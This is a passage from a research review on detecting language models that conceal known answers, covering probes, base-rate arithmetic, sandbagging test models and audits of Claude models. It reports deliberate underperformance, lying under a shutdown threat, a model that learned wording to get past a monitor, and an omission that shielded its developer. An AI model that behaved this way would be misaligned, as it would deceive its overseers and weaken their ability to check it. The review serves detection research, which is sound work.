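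These results suggest that marking an option as correct inside the model can influence which option it picks. But most attempts failed, and Dingeto could not establish that the model needs the direction, because removing it did not give a clear result. The experiment also does not show how the direction contributes to a lie. If a lying model avoids whichever option it recognises as correct, then marking a wrong option as correct should make the model less likely to choose it. Dingeto measured the opposite effect on ordinary choices. Testing the prediction on a model instructed to lie would give much more direct evidence about concealment.

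### Comparison with outputs alone

For use on a deployed model, Dingeto turned the scores into a warning signal:

D = highest option score − score of the option the model chose

In the Sydney example, D is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. If the model had answered Canberra, D would be 0. The direction for this version comes from the unmodified model, so an auditor needs a copy of it.

The detector had to separate wrong answers to known questions from answers to unknown ones. A question counted as known only if the original model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options. The comparison detector used only the model's outputs, such as the confidence of its answer. The table gives AUROCs.

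| Model | Hidden states | Outputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.718 | 0.645 | – |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The hidden states added information in these tests, but less than the recognition rates might suggest. For the model in the first row, the same kind of direction picked out the withheld answer 82% of the time, but D separated known from unknown questions with an AUROC of only 0.718. One reason is that some option always scores highest, even when the model doesn't know the answer. If the model then guesses a different option, D is above zero even though the model had no answer to withhold.

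Detection from outputs alone worked well on the password-locked and circuit-broken models because both tended to give their wrong answers with low confidence. In another experiment, Dingeto compared lies with honest answers to the same questions. As Gemma's lies became more confident, the output-only detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal detector's stayed near 0.95. Reading hidden states may therefore help most with confident lies, although this result comes from one model that was instructed to deceive.

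The method can also work without a list of options. Dingeto sampled answers to trivia questions under two conditions, one meant to draw out the model's ability and one where it might withhold answers, and used the different answers as candidates. In a model trained to underperform, the method picked the correct candidate 74% of the time. A text-only classifier reached 68%, so much of the success could have come from the wording. A detector based on the highest candidate score did better, with an AUROC of 0.776 for telling withheld answers from unknown ones. The procedure depends on the prompt used to draw out the model's ability, because the right answer may never become a candidate if no prompt makes the model produce it.

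### Withholding or ordinary error

Dingeto's main result separates answers a model has from answers it lacks. This is useful for checking a capability test or an attempt at unlearning, but it doesn't explain why a model failed to give an answer it had. His definition counts any wrong output on a known question as concealment. That is a fair assumption for a model trained to answer wrongly, but in an ordinary model the definition would also cover errors caused by a badly placed threshold, a distracting passage or the user's opinion. For example, sycophancy could produce a large D if the model repeated the user's choice while the correct option kept its high score. The warning would then correctly indicate that the model had recognised another answer, but it would not prove withholding.

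Dingeto groups the circuit-broken model with the models that conceal, because it keeps its knowledge and a suitable prompt can bring it out. Under the narrower definition used here, a model conceals only if it also gives wrong answers because it has the right ones. Training that disrupts every answer on a dangerous topic could produce wrong answers whether or not the model has the right ones. The model's high recognition score of 0.90 is equally compatible with disrupting all answers and with avoiding the right ones.

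### From test models to other models

When researchers in these studies told or trained a model to fail, the answers it withheld usually stayed decodable. This doesn't mean that decodable answers are usually withheld. The share that are depends partly on how common withholding is. In the puzzling cases, researchers start from a probe's success, which can have many causes other than withholding.

The results may also depend on how the researchers made their models. Instructions leave a model's weights unchanged, and much of the training was light. Mallen and colleagues mostly trained a small set of added weights. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the share recovered by their best method on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. The drop is modest, but it suggests that deeper changes to a model can make the correct answer harder to read.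 Dingeto's strict selection of known questions probably made answers easier to read, since a model that gives the same answer however the options are ordered is likely to represent that answer clearly. Training a model against a readout of this kind can make the readout fail.

Concealment that arises without deliberate training might look different from the trained kind. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models trained to underperform on tests. In a blind trial, their auditors could not reliably tell these models from harmless ones. They treat such training only as a proxy for a model that hides its abilities to achieve some goal. Direct training can make a model underperform without any written reasoning about it. An auditor then has no written plan to find, and the model may not clearly represent itself as underperforming. Taylor and colleagues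 think a model that did reason about its strategy could be easier to detect for that reason, or harder if it adapted to attempts to draw out its abilities.

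## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers and is concealing the right answer in 10 of those cases. The other 990 are ordinary errors. A probe finds the right answer in 85% of the concealed cases, about the rate Dingeto reported for test models, and in 20% of the ordinary errors. On average it finds 8.5 concealed answers and 198 ordinary ones, so the share of decodable answers that the model is concealing is:

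8.5 / (8.5 + 198) = 0.041

This invented example shows the problem with inferring concealment from a probe's success. In it, decoding the right answer raises the probability of concealment about fourfold, but 96% of the decodable cases are still ordinary errors.

### Which rates matter most

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here are the number of concealed cases divided by the number of ordinary errors:

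odds after decoding = odds before × (decodable share of concealed cases / decodable share of ordinary errors)

In the example, the odds before are 10/990 and the ratio in brackets is 4.25. Other rates give very different results.

| Concealed cases per 1,000 wrong answers | Decodable if concealed | Decodable if an ordinary error | Concealed share of decodable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 20% | 4.1% |
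| 10 | 100% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 85% | 5% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 85% | 1% | 46.2% |
| 1 | 85% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 85% | 20% | 32.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 1.6% |

Even a probe that detected every concealed answer would raise the result only to 4.8%. The result depends mainly on how common concealment is and how often the right answer can be decoded when the model makes an ordinary error. A more powerful probe can even weaken the inference, as in the last row, because it also finds the right answer in most ordinary errors.

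Nobody knows how common concealment is in ordinary models. It is easier to estimate how often a probe can decode the correct answer when a model errs without concealing anything, and that rate can be high. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, a probe decoded the correct answer on 63.4% of the 4B model's errors. If none of those errors involved concealment, decoding the correct answer from another error on this task would multiply the odds of concealment by at most 1.6, even if the probe could decode every concealed answer.

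Raising the probability of concealment from 1% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 99, which no single test is likely to provide. But the ratios of independent tests multiply. If 80% of concealed cases and 5% of ordinary errors passed a second test, the probability would rise from 4.1% to 41%, and a third test of the same strength would raise it to 92%. A second probe on the same hidden states would add much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

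### What each explanation predicts

The table covers cases where a probe has found the right answer but the model has stated a different one. "Either" means the explanation is compatible with both results.

| Explanation | Output scores with a refitted threshold | Probe on another model's activations | Asking the model to verify the right answer | Worked examples or light training | Changing the internal answer | Changing the audience or incentive |
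|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the probe or the text | Worse than the probe | As good as the model's own | Near chance | Help only by teaching the task | No effect | No change |
| Lost at output | As good as the probe | Either | Same bias towards one reply | Large gain | Output score follows | No change, unless wording moves the threshold |
| Recognised but not produced | Good on supplied answers | Either | Accepts it | Small gain | Affects verdicts, not written answers | No change |
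| Unused | Worse than the probe | Either | Either | Gain if they connect the signal to the output | No effect | No change |
| Imitation or approval | Worse than the probe | Either | Accepts it if asked neutrally | Large gain | Output follows weakly or not at all | Answer follows the audience's views |
| Concealment | Worse, perhaps reversed | Either | May reject it | Gain, unless the model resists | Output avoids the new internal answer | Right answer appears for some audiences |

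Refitting the threshold takes very little work, so it makes sense to try it first. If changing that one number corrects the answers, as it did for the small Qwen3 model that always said YES, concealment is hardly needed to explain the errors. Recent commercial models can also be biased toward one answer. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the model's weaker results in one setting to a stronger aversion to "yes".

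Reading the same text with another model helps show whether the signal was already in the text. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, applied probes to the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of Gemini's actions. The probes separated records labelled as falsification from the rest with an AUROC of 0.979. They had no access to Gemini's hidden states, so they can't have detected information that was present only there.

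A detector may also have learned which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that used embeddings, vectors summarising a text, to identify deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed different models' texts, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

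Asking the model whether the right answer is correct is informative mainly when the model says yes. If it says no, it may not be using the internal signal, may tend to answer "no", or may be concealing its verdict too.

Worked examples and light training can bring out an answer under almost any of these explanations. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found that honesty prompts and fine-tuning on general anti-deception data worked best for making lying test models honest. General data has an advantage because a model can't learn a missing chemistry fact from examples of honesty about something else. But Basani, Tan and Li warn that fine-tuning a test model may erase the deceptive behaviour that the auditor wants to measure. The model would then seem to have confessed when training had only overwritten its tendency to lie.

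As with the sycophantic models, changing the internal answer would help because only a concealing model should move away from the new answer. But it is hard to change what the model treats as the answer without also directly influencing its output. Dingeto's steering, which changed fewer than a fifth of ordinary choices, isn't yet precise enough for this.

### Holding the question fixed and changing the audience

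The most direct test for concealment is to change the audience or incentive and see whether the model's answer changes. If a model gives one person the right answer and another person a wrong one, it was able to state the right answer, at least in the first conversation. No probe can establish that. The difficulty of the question can't explain the difference, since both people asked the same question. Finding no difference is weaker evidence against concealment, because a model could conceal an answer from everybody.

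Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used this kind of comparison to collect lies from open models. They asked a question neutrally and then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. In one example, the neutral prompt describes the model as a chess program rated above 1800. The pressure prompt gives its recent rating as 1160 and includes a warning that exceeding 1200 will lead to shutdown and deletion. Given the same position and the same two moves, the model picks the winning move under the neutral prompt and the other move under the pressure prompt.

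The model may be playing worse to avoid deletion, or it may be staying in character, because the second prompt also tells it that it plays at 1160. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the 1160 rating in both prompts and changing only the threat, so that one prompt threatens shutdown above 1200 and the other below 1200.

The pattern of errors can also help distinguish guessing from avoidance. An experimenter can record the model's answers to four-option questions under a neutral prompt, then ask the same questions again under the incentive. If the incentive has no effect, the model should repeat nearly all its earlier answers. If the model is guessing, it should repeat about 25% of them. If it is avoiding its own answers, it should repeat almost none, even on questions it first got wrong. This last result would be good evidence of avoidance, although a model merely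 following an instruction to answer wrongly would produce it too. A subtler model could disguise avoidance as guessing by repeating about a quarter of its answers.

Some contradictions also occur by chance. Hopkins and colleagues found that adding a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, away from the hint as well as towards it. Counting only the changes towards the hint would make these random changes look like sycophancy, so the comparison should also include changes away from it.

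A prompt can even change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, in which case it wasn't lying in either conversation.

### Probes for deceptive intent

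Truth probes are meant to identify the right answer, while another kind of probe is meant to detect deceptive intent and doesn't indicate which answer is right. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained deception probes on hidden states from contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. According to Jayabahu, the probes transferred well to strategic deception outside their training data, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

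In principle, a probe for intent to deceive tests for concealment more directly than a truth probe does. If a truth probe finds the right answer but a good intent probe detects nothing, it becomes more likely that the model failed to state the answer because of an ordinary error. How much more likely depends on how often the intent probe misses deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. At that rate, a negative result cuts the odds of deception to about 27% of what they were, which is useful but far from enough to rule deception out.

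The reliability of a positive result depends more on the base rate of deception. If a model gives 100,000 responses and 100 of them are deceptive, the corrected probe catches about 73 and raises 999 false alarms, so 93% of its alarms are false. Even at the original 96% detection rate, 91% would be false.

Lowering the false-alarm rate can greatly reduce the share of falsified records a probe catches. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%, despite its AUROC of 0.979. These false-alarm rates are per neutral turn, while the detection rates are per record. If an honest record has 20 turns with independent errors, and one alarm is enough to flag it, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 18% of honest records, nearly the same as the 18.9% of falsified records that the probe caught.

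It is also unclear whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. They got the larger gain by choosing the best probe after seeing the results, but their synthetic experiments suggest that the same gain is possible when the type is known beforehand. The choice of instructions used for training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and they think this is because the instructions capture intent rather than the content of particular lies.

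Some probe failures are easier to repair because they come from narrow training data rather than a missing signal. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Gemma 3 models performed poorly on unfamiliar writing styles, but reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on such styles after training on more varied text.

### Why labelled cases of deception are scarce

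All of these scores depend on knowing which responses were deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, the kind they most want to detect. Chughtai, one of those colleagues, also worked on the original intent probe.

Many existing examples could be roleplay. In one, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but wrote the reply as a scene, with details such as rigid posture and locked eyes. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in this dataset, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that treats the exchange as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone.

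Other examples look more like awkward attempts to follow instructions. In an early version of another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice biology question, says the right answer will help make a bioweapon, and demands a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. The dataset's labels would count the wrong letter as deception, but the model's admission suggests that it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

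Behaviour that misleads someone may not be planned. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect that this is a learned habit with no plan behind it, but think it would take further investigation to find out.

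One proposed test is to vary what the model has reason to believe and see how its behaviour changes. If a dog whines at the door because it wants to play, and keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably simply learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model that lies to change a listener's beliefs should have less reason to lie to a listener who already knows the answer.

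Researchers could also use the model's written reasoning to label its lies. This works when the model writes down a plan to deceive, but it labels a lie as honest whenever the plan is unwritten. A detector could therefore score well by recognising only plans that appear in the text. Fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't solve the problem either, because it may only teach the model to give false answers automatically, without planning to deceive.

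Cooney and colleagues tried to meet these objections with 13 test models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One is a new version of the test model that denied knowing the user's gender. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's diary entry into French. The researchers measured each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used hidden states or token probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies the original models were prompted to tell, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models.

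A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs could be read in that reasoning. They acknowledge that this is circular, because checking that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection. A test can therefore only include lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting.

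Hopkins and colleagues had the labelling problem too. When they had GPT-5 check their labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on the corrected labels to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. These detectors rely on the model's own report, so their failure on other kinds of lie does not show that probes would fail in the same way.

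The researchers offer three explanations, none of which involves a model hiding its lies. A model may have no access to the cause of its answer, and so invent a plausible reason for it. It may be responding to a cue by reflex. Or the prompt may have changed its beliefs, so the label is wrong. How the detectors transferred between settings fits the idea that they learned the surface form of each one. For instance, training on one kind of claimed inability helped with the chess example, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

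### Whether contradictions spread into dishonesty

Concealing one answer does not necessarily make a model deceptive in general. An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tested whether training a model on false answers would make it dishonest on other subjects. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to reason about bloggers' gender from their posts and give a definite answer, which was wrong 29% of the time. They trained some copies of the model on its correct conclusions and others on its wrong ones, then tested them all on unrelated material, such as subjects that the Chinese government censors. On those subjects, the copies trained on wrong conclusions were no more slanted or evasive than the others.

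The researchers then selected 34 persuasive but wrong answers. In 74% of these cases, a probe on the model's hidden state from before it began to reason identified the blogger's true gender. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more slanted on censored subjects but did not change its results on a separate test of lying under pressure.

The researchers argue that models are not dishonest in the way people are. Current models exaggerate their work and claim to be finished before they are, but when someone challenges them they act abashed and later do it again, whereas a person would be more likely to cover it up. The researchers suggest that general deceptiveness may require lasting private information and repeated success at concealment.

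The experiment gives a good reason not to treat a mismatch between a probe and an answer as a sign of a deceptive character. It is weaker evidence on whether the model knew the right gender in those 34 cases, because the probe was right on about 25 of them and guessing would be right on about 17. The probe could also have inferred the gender itself from features of the writing style that the hidden states preserved.

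### Evidence from deployed models

Evidence of concealment in a deployed model would be more convincing if nobody had trained or told the model to conceal. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about Anthropic's report on that model, describes a test that comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Anthropic gave the model a search tool whose results the user could not see, and inserted fake results reporting that the company had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. In some cases, the model left the damaging information out of its reply.

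The researchers had put the information in the prompt, so no probe was needed to show that the model had it. It is harder to tell whether the model left it out to protect Anthropic or because it doubted the search results. Inserting the same story about a different company would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic followed up by monitoring the model's internal features, but its report describes the model as internally conflating roleplay with deception, so an active "deception" feature would not establish why the model omitted the information.

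Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Another Claude model graded transcripts for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. In an account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported no explicit sandbagging but warned that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected if the model never put it into words.

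Anthropic inhibited Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, then evaluated its behaviour and its knowledge of biology. This resembles changing the audience, because the questions can stay the same while the model's recognition of the test changes. A higher score would suggest that recognising the test had been lowering the model's score, provided that an equally strong random change to its internal representations did not also raise it.

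*Section 4b* describes an automated system that monitored features related to deception and other concerns during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Such a system can pick out transcripts for closer study, but an active feature does not identify an answer that the model is withholding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, which is a broad judgment rather than a test for withheld answers.

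The most specific findings here are that Opus 4.5 omitted information in a staged test and that Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging in the Opus 4.6 transcripts it reviewed. Neither finding shows from a model's internals that it withheld the right answer to a factual question without being trained or told to, and neither rules this out.
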